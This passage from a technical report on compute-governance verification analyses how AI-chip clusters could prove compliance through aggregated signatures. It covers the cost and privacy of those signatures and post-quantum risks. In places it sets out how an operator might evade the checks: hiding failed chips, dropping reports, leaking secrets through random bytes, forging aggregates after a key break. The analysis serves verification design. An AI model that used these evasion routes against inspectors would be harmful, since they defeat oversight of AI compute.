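Identifying ten failed chips among 10,000 adds only about 14 bytes to a 96-byte signature, or 20 bytes if each chip is listed by a two-byte number. Even a list with one bit per chip takes 1,250 bytes, less than a single H100 attestation report. An operator therefore can't reasonably withhold the failed chips' identities to save space.

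### Guessing a hidden signer set

An operator might try to hide which chips are missing by sending the aggregate signature without the list. The verifier then can't run the usual check, because it doesn't know which keys to subtract from apk. The operator could send the remaining sum, apk_0, but the verifier has to reject it, because the operator could make up a sum whose secret key it knows, as in a rogue-key attack.

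The verifier can often work out the list by trial and error instead. Suppose the operator names the six deviating chips but not the four that are missing from the sum. For each chip j, the verifier computes g_j = e(pk_j, H(m_0)). It then takes the value that the right side of the check would have if no chip were missing, and divides it by the actual left side:

D = e(apk − apk_1, H(m_0)) · e(apk_1, H(m_1)) / e(P, σ)

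The contributions of all the chips that signed cancel out, so D is the product of the g_j values of the missing chips.

If only one chip is missing, D equals that chip's g_j, and the verifier identifies the chip in at most 10,000 trials. In the toy cluster, with H(m_0) = 4, the three values of g_j are 2, 6 and 18 modulo 23. If the aggregate signature is 7, D is 9/13, which is 6 modulo 23, so chip 2 is missing.

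Four missing chips a, b, c and d would take far too many trials one set at a time, but the verifier can split the problem in half:

g_a · g_b = D / (g_c · g_d)

It multiplies the values for every pair of chips, about 50 million products, and stores them in a table. It then divides D by each product and looks up the result in the table. A match identifies all four chips. At the speeds Ambrosin and colleagues measured on their small rented server, the 10,000 pairings would take 77 seconds and the multiplications about two hours. The table would fit in 600 megabytes.

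For six missing chips, the table would hold 167 billion products and take up about two terabytes, which a government could manage. For ten, it would need about 8 × 10^17 products, which is infeasible. But chips in the same server often fail together, and an outsider who suspects this can search 1,250 servers instead of 10,000 chips.

Anyone who holds the public keys can run this search, including every reader of a public registry log. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, similarly note that an authority that can only confirm or reject a suspected set of signers can still identify the signers in a small group by testing every possible set. They also explain why a scheme that hides the signers must add fresh randomness to each combined signature. Without it, as in BLS aggregates, the same signers always produce the same signature on the same message,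 so an observer can see whether the set has changed.

### Subtracting one aggregate from another

Two aggregates on the same message can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose the operator of the toy cluster sends one government the aggregate for all three chips, which is 5, and another government the aggregate for chips 1 and 3, which is 7. The difference is 5 − 7 = −2, or 9 modulo 11, which is chip 2's signature.

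The same thing happens whenever two signer sets differ by one chip, for example if a slow chip answers after the operator has sent out a first aggregate. Suppose ten chips are missing from the first aggregate and nine from the second, and the operator withholds both lists of missing chips. Guessing either list is impractical, but anyone with both aggregates can subtract one from the other, test the difference against each of the 10,000 keys, and identify the late chip. Similarly, subtracting the aggregates of all the other racks from the cluster's aggregate gives the remaining rack's signature.

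Anyone who holds an isolated signature can prove to others that the chip was running in that round, which the operator may not want to disclose. The signature doesn't help them forge a report, because the chip did sign m_0. The operator can prevent this disclosure by sending everyone the same aggregate for each nonce. Subtracting aggregates from different rounds doesn't isolate a signature, because each round's nonce gives a different H(m_0).

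Isolating one signature from a single aggregate is as hard as forging one. Someone who could do it could take chip 1's key pk_1, pick a number r, and pretend that a second chip has the key rP − pk_1. The aggregate of the two chips' signatures on any message m would then be rH(m), which they could compute themselves. Isolating chip 1's part would give them chip 1's signature on m.

This also limits an aggregator that wants to drop reports, because it can't remove one chip's signature from a total that others added up. If the eight chips in a server added up their signatures among themselves over encrypted links, the operator would have to drop all eight to hide one.

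### What silence can mean

When a chip's report is missing, the evidence from that round looks the same whether the chip broke down, its message got lost, or the operator discarded the report.

Asokan and colleagues avoid the question by counting silent devices as compromised, since a device that doesn't answer isn't working correctly either way. An operator then gains nothing by dropping a bad report. But the rule also counts a device with a dead power supply as compromised, so the verifier of a large cluster has to allow for some ordinary faults. The verifier also has to choose a deadline, and Carpent and colleagues note that a short one causes frequent false alarms while a long one causes needless delay.

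The number of silent chips is some evidence of whether they failed by chance. If an average round has three silent chips and chips fail independently, ten or more will be silent in about one round in 900, or roughly once every five weeks if rounds are hourly. A verifier that sees this every day has good reason to investigate, although a single power fault could also silence a whole server or rack.

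A list of the chips that failed to sign is better evidence than a count of them. A verifier that receives only counts can't tell whether three different chips fail to sign each hour or the same three have failed all year. The first pattern suggests a bad network, and the second suggests chips that are broken, sold or being used for something else. A verifier that knows which chips failed can require the operator to repair or hand over any chip that doesn't sign for a week. An operator could still hide a few chips at a time, but it would have to keep interrupting their work to bring them back for a check.

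Besides retrying with a fresh nonce, the verifier can demand records of a chip's past measurements. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes devices that measure themselves on a schedule and store the authenticated results until someone collects them. Malware on the device can delete these records but can't forge them. A healthy chip that missed three rounds because of a network fault could later supply its records for those hours. The operator would have to explain any gap in the records.

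ERASMUS authenticates its records with a key that the device shares with the verifier, but its designers say it would also work with public-key signatures, which an outside inspector would need. The records contain no nonce from the verifier, so their dates depend entirely on a clock inside the device that software can't change. An operator that could change the clock could run forbidden firmware during one scheduled measurement, delete the record, turn the clock back, and measure approved firmware for the same time slot. An operator that owns the hardware might be able to attack the clock directly. The records also miss forbidden work that starts and finishes between two measurements, though irregular measurement times make such work riskier for the operator.

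Records kept by a chip's neighbours could also help explain why it didn't report. *Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale*, by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, describes DARPA, a protocol in which devices regularly exchange signed, dated messages called heartbeats and log the ones they receive. The protocol is meant to detect an attacker who takes a device away to extract its keys, and it assumes this takes some minimum time. In a cluster, if seven chips in a server logged a heartbeat from the eighth at noon, but the aggregator listed the eighth as silent in the noon round, that chip was probably running and something stopped its report. An operator can defeat this check by also cutting the chip off from its neighbours, but then the chip can't easily take part in a large computation with them.

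### Why an operator might object to names

Naming the failed chips lets the verifier follow up, but it can also disclose facts unrelated to compliance. Serial numbers may show when an operator bought its chips and in what quantities. If the registry numbers chips by position, the list of failures shows which racks contain failed chips. A list of chips with outdated firmware could help an attacker choose targets.

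The designers of earlier protocols had similar concerns. Asokan and colleagues give the example of a factory that hires an outside company for maintenance. The company's staff may need to check that the machines are in order without learning their exact setup. SANA is also meant to work without giving the verifier details such as the network's layout, but Ambrosin and colleagues say that it doesn't address the link between a device's identity and its software. For privacy, they suggest secure channels, which keep the names from eavesdroppers. That may be enough if the operator trusts the verifier, but it doesn't help if the operator wants to keep the names from the verifier itself, for instance because the verifier is a rival government.

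### Designs that disclose less

The simplest design reports only a count, but the verifier then needs a reason to believe the count. In SEDA, the verifier has to trust every device that passes results up the tree.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can replace this trust. In Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues' *PIRANHAS* (2026), each device proves that it is genuine and in an approved state, and devices along the way merge these proofs into one. To prevent double counting, each device adds a tag computed from a secret key and the challenge, and the verifier counts the distinct tags. A device that answers the same challenge twice produces the same tag, but its tags for different challenges look unrelated.

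The tags would also let the verifier detect a chip that attests for two clusters with separate registries, without learning the chip's identity. If both clusters answer the same challenge, the chip produces the same tag in each.

Hiding the failed chips' names takes much more data than sending them. In the version suited to large groups, the merged proof takes about 130 kilobytes. If each tag takes 32 bytes, 9,990 of them add another 320 kilobytes. The total is about 30,000 times the 14 bytes needed to name the ten failed chips. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which computes each device's answers to future challenges and could leak them. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious device in the network can still drop messages.

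An operator could instead keep BLS signatures and prove in zero knowledge that at least 9,990 registered chips signed m_0. The operator would have to hide the aggregate signature too, because anyone who saw it could test guesses about which chips were missing.

In a group signature scheme, a manager gives every member of a group a signing key. Anyone can check that some member signed, but only the holder of a tracing key can find out which one. Attestation already uses a related method. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) explain in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* that TPMs first relied on a trusted third party, called a privacy CA, to protect their identities. Because this party raised privacy concerns, the TPM's designers added direct anonymous attestation, which is based on group signatures but has no tracing key. Intel extended it for the protected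 memory areas in its processors, under the name EPID.

These methods suit a single computer that has to prove it is genuine without being identified. In a cluster, the verifier would receive ten thousand separate signatures, which don't aggregate the way BLS signatures do. If nobody could link signatures from the same chip, one healthy chip could sign ten thousand times undetected. Direct anonymous attestation can prevent this with tags similar to those in PIRANHAS.

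Boneh and Komlo add tracing to a threshold signature, which would otherwise hide from everyone which members signed. In their scheme, TAPS, the machine that combines the signatures works in three steps:

1. It makes a joint signature that identifies the signers.
2. It encrypts this signature with the public key of a tracing authority.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid, and signs the result.

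The public learns only that enough members signed, while an authority with the tracing key can decrypt the signature and read the signers' names. An operator could run the combiner, since operators already know which chips failed. An international body could hold the tracing key, or several governments could each hold a share. A dishonest combiner could leak the names, but it couldn't forge a signature or attribute one to members who hadn't signed. Boneh and Komlo considered having the combiner keep a record of who signed instead, but rejected this because someone could delete an entry or never make one.

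A TAPS signature for ten thousand chips takes at least 1,250 bytes even if only ten are missing, because its length mustn't reveal how many signed. The two practical versions are larger. On a 256-bit curve, one would take about 970 kilobytes. The other would take about nine kilobytes, but tracing a signature would require around ten billion steps. Boneh and Komlo had groups of fewer than twenty in mind. The scheme also combines exactly as many signatures as the threshold requires. If the threshold were 9,900 and ten chips failed to sign m_0, the authority would see 100 chips missing, because the scheme would leave out 90 that had signed.

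Later researchers have criticised how much TAPS leaves to the tracing authority. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object to its centralised design and its assumptions about the combiner and the authority. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds witnesses to provide the missing check on tracing. An operator would probably want a similar check, since the authority could otherwise trace every round unnoticed.

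Pseudonymous keys need no new cryptography. The chip maker certifies that each BLS key belongs to a genuine chip but leaves out the serial number, and the registry lists the keys in random order. The verifier can then see that key 4,217 has not signed anything for three weeks without learning which physical chip it belongs to. If the verifier wants to investigate, the maker can disclose that one chip's serial number, and an inspector can ask to see the chip. Ordinary aggregates and the 14-byte list of failures still work.

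Because the verifier can no longer check serial numbers for duplicates, it has to trust the maker to certify only one key per chip. Pseudonyms also leak some information over time. Eight keys that always go silent together probably belong to one server, and a new key in the registry reveals a replacement. Registering fresh keys every month would break these links, but the verifier would then have to ask the maker whether a chip that was silent in May was also silent in June.

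Pseudonymous keys seem the best compromise for a verifier that has to follow up on individual chips, as long as both sides trust whoever holds the list of serial numbers.

| Design | What the verifier learns | Who can name a failed chip | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count passed up a tree | Number of chips that passed | The chip's neighbours | Every chip that passes results up |
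| Zero-knowledge count | Number of distinct chips that passed | Nobody, from the proof alone | The manufacturer |
| Group signatures | That some genuine chip made each signature | The holder of the tracing key | The group's manager |
| Direct anonymous attestation | The same | Nobody, from the signatures alone | The issuer of the chips' credentials |
| Traceable threshold signature | That enough chips signed | The tracing authority | Whoever sets up the keys, and the authority to trace when needed |
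| Pseudonymous keys | Which keys failed in each round | Whoever holds the list of serial numbers | The maker, to certify one key per chip |

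## What verification costs for ten thousand chips

A verifier with one processor core takes between a millisecond and half a minute to check ten thousand chips, depending on the signature scheme, and the smallest evidence isn't always the quickest to check.

### The timings in the BLS draft

In their draft specification, Boneh and colleagues give timings for a typical laptop. One ECDSA check takes 79 microseconds and one BLS check takes 2,700 microseconds, or 2.7 milliseconds. Both figures are for roughly 128-bit security, so ECDSA is on a 256-bit curve here. For ten thousand chips they imply the following:

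- ECDSA signatures, checked one by one, take 0.8 seconds.
- BLS signatures, checked one by one, take 27 seconds.
- A BLS aggregate over ten thousand different messages needs 10,001 pairings at about 1.35 milliseconds each, or 13.5 seconds.
- A BLS aggregate on one common message takes 2.7 milliseconds, if the verifier already has the sum of the public keys.

Aggregating signatures on different messages saves a lot of bytes, but verifying them takes about 17 times as long as verifying ordinary ECDSA signatures. BLS saves time only if nearly all the chips sign the same message.

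A small experiment posted on a software forum, *BLS signature aggregation performance*, shows the same order among the BLS options. With 100 signatures, separate checks took 6.4 seconds, an aggregate over different messages took 3.6 seconds, and an aggregate on one message took 0.6 seconds. The library was slow, so only the ratios matter. Based on the number of pairings, checking an aggregate on one message should be 100 times as fast as separate checks, but it was only 11 times as fast. The extra time probably went on adding up keys and signatures.

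### Current software and P-384

BLS software has become faster. On recent machines, the widely used blst library takes about 1.2 milliseconds to check one signature. In a batch of 128 signatures on different messages, it takes about 0.6 milliseconds per signature, partly because a pairing has two stages and a product of many pairings needs the second stage only once. At that rate, checking an aggregate signature over ten thousand different messages takes about 6 seconds.

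Newer Intel processors can be faster still because they have instructions that do eight multiplications at once. Cheng, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025) used these instructions on a laptop processor running at 1.2 gigahertz and cut a pairing from blst's 2.35 million clock cycles to about 1.2 million. Liu, Cheng and colleagues extended this to the whole scheme in *Efficient SIMD Implementation of the BLS Signature Scheme Using Intel AVX-512* (2026), making it at least 1.57 times as fast as blst. At that speed, the 6 seconds would fall to about 4.

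ECDSA verification is slower if the chips use P-384 instead of P-256. The numbers are 1.5 times as long, so each multiplication takes about 2.25 times the work, and verifying a signature takes 1.5 times as many multiplications. Scaling up the draft's 79 microseconds gives about 0.27 milliseconds per signature, or 2.7 seconds for ten thousand. A library without code tuned for P-384 could take two or three times as long.

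Separate ECDSA checks on P-384 are still faster than verifying an aggregate over different messages, though by a much smaller margin, and they offer far more security. At a security level similar to the aggregate's, separate checks remain much faster. Verifying ten thousand Ed25519 signatures takes about 0.2 seconds at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

The table applies both sets of timings to the example cluster. It assumes that the aggregator has discarded the one invalid signature and that the verifier already has every chip's key and the sum of all the keys. The sizes are for P-384 and BLS12-381.

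| Method | Bytes sent | Main work for the verifier | Time with the draft's figures | Time with current software and P-384 | Exchanges with the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's ECDSA reports, checked singly | 37 to 47 million | 20,000 point multiplications | 0.8 s | 2.7 s | 1 |
| ECDSA signatures on the default message, checked singly | 960,000 | 20,000 point multiplications | 0.8 s | 2.7 s | 1 |
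| The same signatures, checked as a batch | 961,000 | 20,000 multiplications with shared doublings | 0.3 s | 1 s | 1 |
| Half-aggregated Schnorr signatures | 490,000 | 20,000 multiplications with shared doublings | 0.3 s | 1 s | 1 |
| Schnorr multi-signatures | 260 | 4 point multiplications | 0.2 ms | 0.5 ms | 2 |
| BLS signatures, checked singly | 960,000 | 20,000 pairings | 27 s | 12 s | 1 |
| BLS aggregate, a different message from each chip | 164 | 9,997 pairings | 13.5 s | 6 s | 1 |
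| BLS optimistic aggregate | 164 | 3 pairings | 4 ms | 2 ms | 1 |

Some of these figures depend on favourable conditions. If an invalid signature gets into the batch, finding it takes another second or two, and the batch is then no faster than separate checks. The 164-byte figure for different messages holds only if the verifier can work out each message itself, for example because the messages differ only in serial number. If each chip adds a 32-byte random value, the evidence grows by 320,000 bytes. Schnorr multi-signatures are the quickest to check, but they need the second exchange, with its risk of restarts. Using hashed coefficients instead of proofs of possession adds about a quarter of a second for each new signer set.

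### How Ethereum does it

Ethereum combines far more BLS signatures than any AI cluster would need to. Its validators vote on new blocks, and each has locked up at least 32 ether, the network's currency. One company can run thousands of validators. Lido, a service that stakes other people's ether, put the total number of validators at about 880,000 in July 2026. It is merging many of its own into larger ones, which it expects to reduce the total to about 628,000 and the number of voting messages by 29%. According to The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026), the merging began on 27 July and could take up to six months.

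Voting follows a fixed timetable of 12-second slots, and each validator votes once every 32 slots:

1. With 880,000 validators, about 27,500 vote in each slot. They are split among roughly 64 committees of about 430 members.
2. The members of a committee normally sign the same message, which names the block they consider the latest.
3. A lottery picks about 16 aggregators in each committee. As eth2book's *Part 2* explains, each member signs the slot number, and the resulting signature decides whether that member is an aggregator. Nobody else can predict the outcome, but anyone can check it afterwards.
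4. The aggregators add up the signatures they have received and publish the totals 8 seconds into the slot. The next block includes the best total from each committee.

Ethereum's signed message used to contain the committee's number, so different committees always signed different messages. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) notes that developers removed this field for efficiency in the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. Leaving serial numbers out of a chip's default message has the same purpose.

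*Quantum Disruption* (Mallick, Zeldin and colleagues, 2025) puts the voting data that Ethereum stores at a few kilobytes per slot. Separate signatures alone would take about 2.6 megabytes per slot, or 19 gigabytes a day, and every full participant would have to download them.

Checking still takes a noticeable amount of computing time. With 64 committees and 16 aggregators in each, about a thousand totals circulate in every slot. Checking them at 1.2 milliseconds each takes over a second of one core's time in every twelve-second slot, not counting individual votes. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AVXPoS*, describe BLS checking as a recurring load that competes with a validator's other work. They reorganised how Prysm, a program for running validators, groups its checks, and made checking 1.44 to 2.10 times as fast at batch sizes typical of real traffic. An older proposal, *Sticking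 to 8192 signatures per slot post-SSF*, calls 28,000 signatures per slot "a very high load" and argues for 8,192, which is close to the size of the example cluster.

Collecting the signatures takes longer than the arithmetic. *Bimodal Aggregate Attestations* (ethPandaOps, 2026) found that in one day's Ethereum traffic in February 2026, about 28% of the aggregates arrived in a second wave, 14 to 16 seconds after the start of the slot, when the next slot had already begun. *Wonderboom* (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting every validator's vote in every slot through a deeper tree with direct connections. In simulation, this method combined and checked a million signatures in under four seconds on four cores, even with a third of the validators faulty. Adding up public keys took the most computation. With 99% of validators taking part, two cores were enough.

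### What a cluster can borrow from Ethereum

A common message, a fixed numbering of signers, a list with one bit per signer and precautions against double counting would all work for chips. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) points out that if two partial totals share a signer, adding them counts that signer's signature twice. So Ethereum's software has to track which signers are in each total. A cluster can avoid the problem by assigning each chip to exactly one aggregator.

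Having many aggregators helps less. Ethereum picks about 16 per committee so that at least one is likely to be honest. Avarikioti and colleagues calculate that more than six committees a day would still have no honest aggregator if a third of validators were dishonest. In a cluster, the operator may own every aggregator, so adding more doesn't protect a report the operator wants to drop.

Ethereum can also tolerate missing some votes, because it needs only two thirds of the votes to make a block final, but an inspector cares about even the last ten chips in ten thousand. Ethereum spreads its voters over 32 slots to limit the load. A cluster is small enough for all its chips to answer at once, and they should, because the operator could switch them between states if they took turns.

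### Costs that remain

A two-millisecond check covers only one round's signatures. The verifier must also confirm that the keys are genuine. Each time the keys change, it takes about 8 seconds to check the registry's roughly 30,000 certificate signatures on P-384 and about 12 seconds to check its 10,000 proofs of possession with blst. The earlier three-minute estimate for the proofs came from SANA's much slower server.

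The verifier must also keep checking for revoked certificates. If each query to NVIDIA's online service took a tenth of a second, ten thousand queries in a row would take about 17 minutes, far longer than any of the signature checks in the table. The verifier could send many queries at once, or the chip maker could publish a single signed list of revoked chips.

A laptop can compare the 640,000 measurement records in ten thousand reports with their reference values in well under a second. A default message saves this work, but someone still has to decide which firmware versions are acceptable.

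A round also can't finish until the slowest chip has answered. On the draft's laptop, a BLS signature takes 370 microseconds and an ECDSA signature takes 37, but a chip's small security processor could need up to a second for BLS. A verifier of separate signatures can check each one as it arrives, so if the answers come in over several seconds, it has little left to check at the deadline. Cutting the checking time from 2.7 seconds to 2 milliseconds may therefore barely shorten the round.

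### Whether a cluster needs compression

An inspector who checks one cluster every hour doesn't need aggregate signatures. A single core can verify the ECDSA signatures for ten thousand chips in about three seconds. The full reports total about 42 megabytes, which a one-gigabit link can transfer in a third of a second. A year of hourly reports fits on an ordinary disk. Without aggregation, the chips can keep their existing hardware keys, and the inspector can check each chip's evidence separately.

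The operator can also shrink today's reports without new cryptography. If the verifier can predict everything in a healthy chip's report except the signature and the chip's own random value, the operator needs to send only those two items. They take 128 bytes per chip, or 1.3 megabytes for the cluster. The verifier rebuilds each report and checks its signature as usual.

Any case for BLS has to be made against this 1.3 megabytes, and not only against the full reports.

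| | Full reports | Signatures and random values only | BLS optimistic aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 42 MB | 1.3 MB | 164 bytes |
| Hourly rounds for ten years | 3.7 TB | 112 GB | 14 MB |
| One round over a link of 9,600 bits per second | 9.7 hours | 18 minutes | 0.14 seconds |
| One round on a device 1,000 times slower than a laptop core | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 2 seconds |

Fifty governments checking the same cluster would each need three seconds, so having many verifiers doesn't justify compression on its own. The number of verifiers starts to matter when each one also checks many clusters. A thousand clusters with ten million chips between them would produce 42 gigabytes of full reports an hour, or 1.3 gigabytes in the shorter form, and checking them would keep one core busy for 45 minutes of every hour. A government could easily handle that, but a newspaper or a private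 citizen might not want to. Aggregation would reduce the load to 164 kilobytes and two seconds of work, which a phone or an old laptop could handle. Ethereum needs aggregation for much the same reason, since ordinary participants check everyone's votes for themselves.

**Even with very frequent rounds**, aggregation mainly saves storage and traffic. Checking ECDSA signatures separately would use about a quarter of one core with a round every ten seconds, and three cores with a round every second. Chips that take up to a second to make a BLS signature might not keep up with one-second rounds.

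**Narrow or one-way links.** An operator may refuse to connect its cluster to an inspector's network, and allow only a slow serial cable or a data diode, a device that lets data out but not in. BLS evidence gets through the slowest of these links in a moment. (With a data diode, the nonce has to arrive some other way, for example from a public source of random numbers.)

On such links, BLS aggregates also make it harder for malicious firmware to leak secrets, which may matter more to the operator than speed. An ECDSA signer chooses a random number for every signature, and each of today's reports also contains 32 random bytes. Malicious firmware could undetectably replace those bytes with encrypted secrets. Ten thousand chips could leak 320 kilobytes per round, or 2.8 gigabytes in a year of hourly rounds. A BLS key has only one valid signature for each message, so the aggregate has no room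 for hidden data. The list of missing chips could still carry some, but only a few bytes at a time, and each use would make healthy chips look as if they had failed.

Ten years of full reports from one cluster fit on a single disk, so compression matters only for an archive of many clusters. For a thousand clusters, the full reports would take up 3.7 petabytes and the aggregates 14 gigabytes. Either kind of archive also needs the old versions of the registry.

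**A small trusted checking device.** Two rival governments may not trust each other's servers, or any machine too complicated to examine. They could agree on a simple device whose design and software both have inspected. If it ran a thousand times slower than a laptop, it would take 45 minutes to check ten thousand ECDSA signatures and about two seconds to check the BLS aggregate. Instead of storing ten thousand keys, it could store only their sum and the root of a hash tree built over the list of keys. For each of the ten exceptions, the operator would supply the chip's key and the 14 hashes that connect it to the root, about 7 kilobytes for all ten.

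## Post-quantum ways to combine attestations

A large quantum computer could work out a chip's secret key from its public key, which would break BLS, Schnorr and ECDSA signatures. In December 2026, US agencies warned of newly found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Some cryptographers suspect that ordinary computers now threaten elliptic curves of about the size BLS uses.

### How a quantum computer would find a secret key

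Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds repetitions in a function. For a public key pk = xP, the useful function is

f(a, b) = aP + b·pk

Raising a by x and lowering b by 1 adds xP and subtracts pk, which leaves the result unchanged because pk = xP. In the toy cluster, chip 1 has the secret key 3, so f(a + 3, b − 1) always equals f(a, b), and anyone who finds this pattern learns the key. An ordinary computer needs about √q steps to find it, while a quantum computer's work grows only as a small power of the number of digits in q.

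Larger curves therefore give little protection. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024) tells operators of classified systems that bigger RSA or elliptic-curve keys don't address the quantum threat and that both methods need replacing. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a powerful enough quantum computer would break existing authentication protocols as well as encryption.

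Someone with a quantum computer in 2036 could forge a report and date it 2026, though this wouldn't affect a verifier that had checked its evidence in 2026. As with an extracted key, the remedy is to record a hash of each round in a public log, because hash functions hold up much better against quantum computers.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers to break. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

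Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

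The official statements don't specify which algorithms are weaker or by how much. Most beliefs about this come from one list in the NSA's advisory of unapproved algorithms that operators should look for. The list includes elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature scheme, and pairing-based cryptography. The advisory still allows P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for root certificates during the transition.

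Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies report no leap in quantum hardware. If this is right, P-384 might serve as a stopgap.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The advisory would therefore list the same choices with or without a new attack. This objection weakens the argument from the list, though it doesn't explain what the companies found. Both writers recommend migrating quickly.

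Later reports are more specific but rest on weaker evidence. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the cryptography company StarkWare, estimated that the number of steps in an attack might be roughly the cube root of the group's size, instead of the square root. EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this.

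Web companies are acting without waiting for confirmation. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027.

### How exposed BLS12-381 is

Although BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, its group order q has only 255 bits. The amount of computation needed for the best published general attack depends on q, so the longer coordinates add no security.

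Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates that a cube-root attack would break a 256-bit curve in about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, using perhaps $100 million of energy. P-384 would fall from 192 bits of security to 128. If the number of steps depends on the group order q, BLS12-381 would also have 85 bits of security.

Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any attack that only adds points, without using their coordinates, needs about √q steps on an ordinary computer. A cube-root attack would therefore have to exploit the coordinates, and the number of steps it needs might depend on their length rather than on q. In that case, BLS12-381 might keep about 127 bits of security. Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can tell which estimate is closer, or whether either applies.

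The NSA's list names pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda takes this as another hint about 256-bit curves, because most pairing systems use groups of about that size. But the NSA had never approved pairings for these systems, so their presence on a list of unapproved methods is weak evidence of a new attack on them. Pairings do carry one additional risk, because an attacker can use the pairing to move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve into the finite field GT. Progress on discrete logarithms in either the curve or the field could therefore break BLS.

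Aggregation also makes a single break more valuable. An operator that computed the discrete logarithm of apk could sign m_0 for all ten thousand chips in every round until the keys changed. To hide only 500 chips, it could compute the discrete logarithm of the sum of their keys. Proofs of possession wouldn't help, since every key is genuine. With separate ECDSA signatures, the operator would have to find 500 private keys or the maker's certificate key, which is a single target in both designs.

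### Why ML-DSA signatures don't add up

NIST's main replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The NSA requires its largest version, ML-DSA-87, for classified systems.

ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature with lists of polynomials in place of curve points. The public key contains a matrix A and a value t, which is A times a short secret s plus a small error. "Short" means that all the coefficients are small. To sign, the chip picks a random short y, hashes the message with the leading digits of Ay to get c, and computes

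z = y + cs

The verifier recomputes the leading digits from Az − ct, checks that they hash to c, and checks that z is short. Without the last check, anyone could solve the equation with ordinary algebra.

Adding the signatures fails for three reasons:

- Each chip has its own y and therefore its own c, just as separate Schnorr signers do.
- ML-DSA hashes the public key together with the message, so even chips that sign m_0 don't sign quite the same text.
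- The sum isn't short. A typical coefficient in a sum of ten thousand z-values would be around 30 million, but the arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. The total wraps around and looks like a random number.

Interactive lattice multi-signatures can solve the first problem by making the chips agree on a common c, but a chip that drops out halfway can force a restart, as it can with multi-signatures on ordinary curves.

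The uncompressed signatures are large:

| Scheme | One signature | 10,000 signatures | 10,000 public keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | 0.96 MB | 0.49 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 24.2 MB | 13.1 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 33.1 MB | 19.5 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 46.3 MB | 25.9 MB |

With ML-DSA-87, each signature alone would take up as much space as a complete report does today. For ten thousand chips, an operator that sent only the signatures and the chips' random values would need to send 47 megabytes per round instead of 1.3. A one-gigabit link could still carry this in under half a second, but the slow 9,600-bit-per-second link would need almost eleven hours instead of 18 minutes. Checking speed is less of a problem, because optimised ML-DSA software can check ten thousand signatures in a second or two on one core.

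### Hash-based signatures and succinct proofs

A hash-based signature needs no assumption about lattices or curves. XMSS, the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme, builds one from hash chains:

1. The chip picks a secret number and hashes it 15 times in a row. The final value is public.
2. To sign a digit d between 0 and 15, the chip reveals the value after d hashes. The verifier hashes it another 15 − d times and compares the result with the public value.
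3. A 256-bit message hash has 64 such digits, so the chip uses 64 chains. Three more sign a checksum, which stops a forger from moving forward along the chains to sign larger digits.
4. These 67 chains can safely sign only one message. The chip prepares many sets of chains, combines them in a hash tree, and publishes the tree's root as its public key.

A standard XMSS signature takes 2,820 bytes when the tree holds about a million one-time keys, enough to sign once an hour for over a century. Ten thousand of these signatures take up 28 megabytes.

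If a chip uses the same set for two messages, its signatures reveal two points on many of the chains, and a forger can combine them to sign other messages. The chip therefore has to keep a record of used sets that survives power cuts. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* notes that Ethereum's participants sign exactly once per period, so software can tie each set to one period. A cluster can do the same with numbered rounds. An operator could use up a chip's set by sending it a false nonce first, but this would only stop the chip from signing, which the operator can do anyway. Resetting the chip's counter would be much more dangerous, so the counter needs tamper-resistant storage.

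SLH-DSA, a related NIST standard, has no counter to reset, but checking its signatures takes roughly ten times as many hashes, according to the same post.

To compress the signatures, the aggregator can make a succinct proof that it checked them correctly, as the BEATS system does for ECDSA:

1. The aggregator runs a fixed program on all the signatures. Its public inputs are m_0, a hash of the registry, and the list of exceptions.
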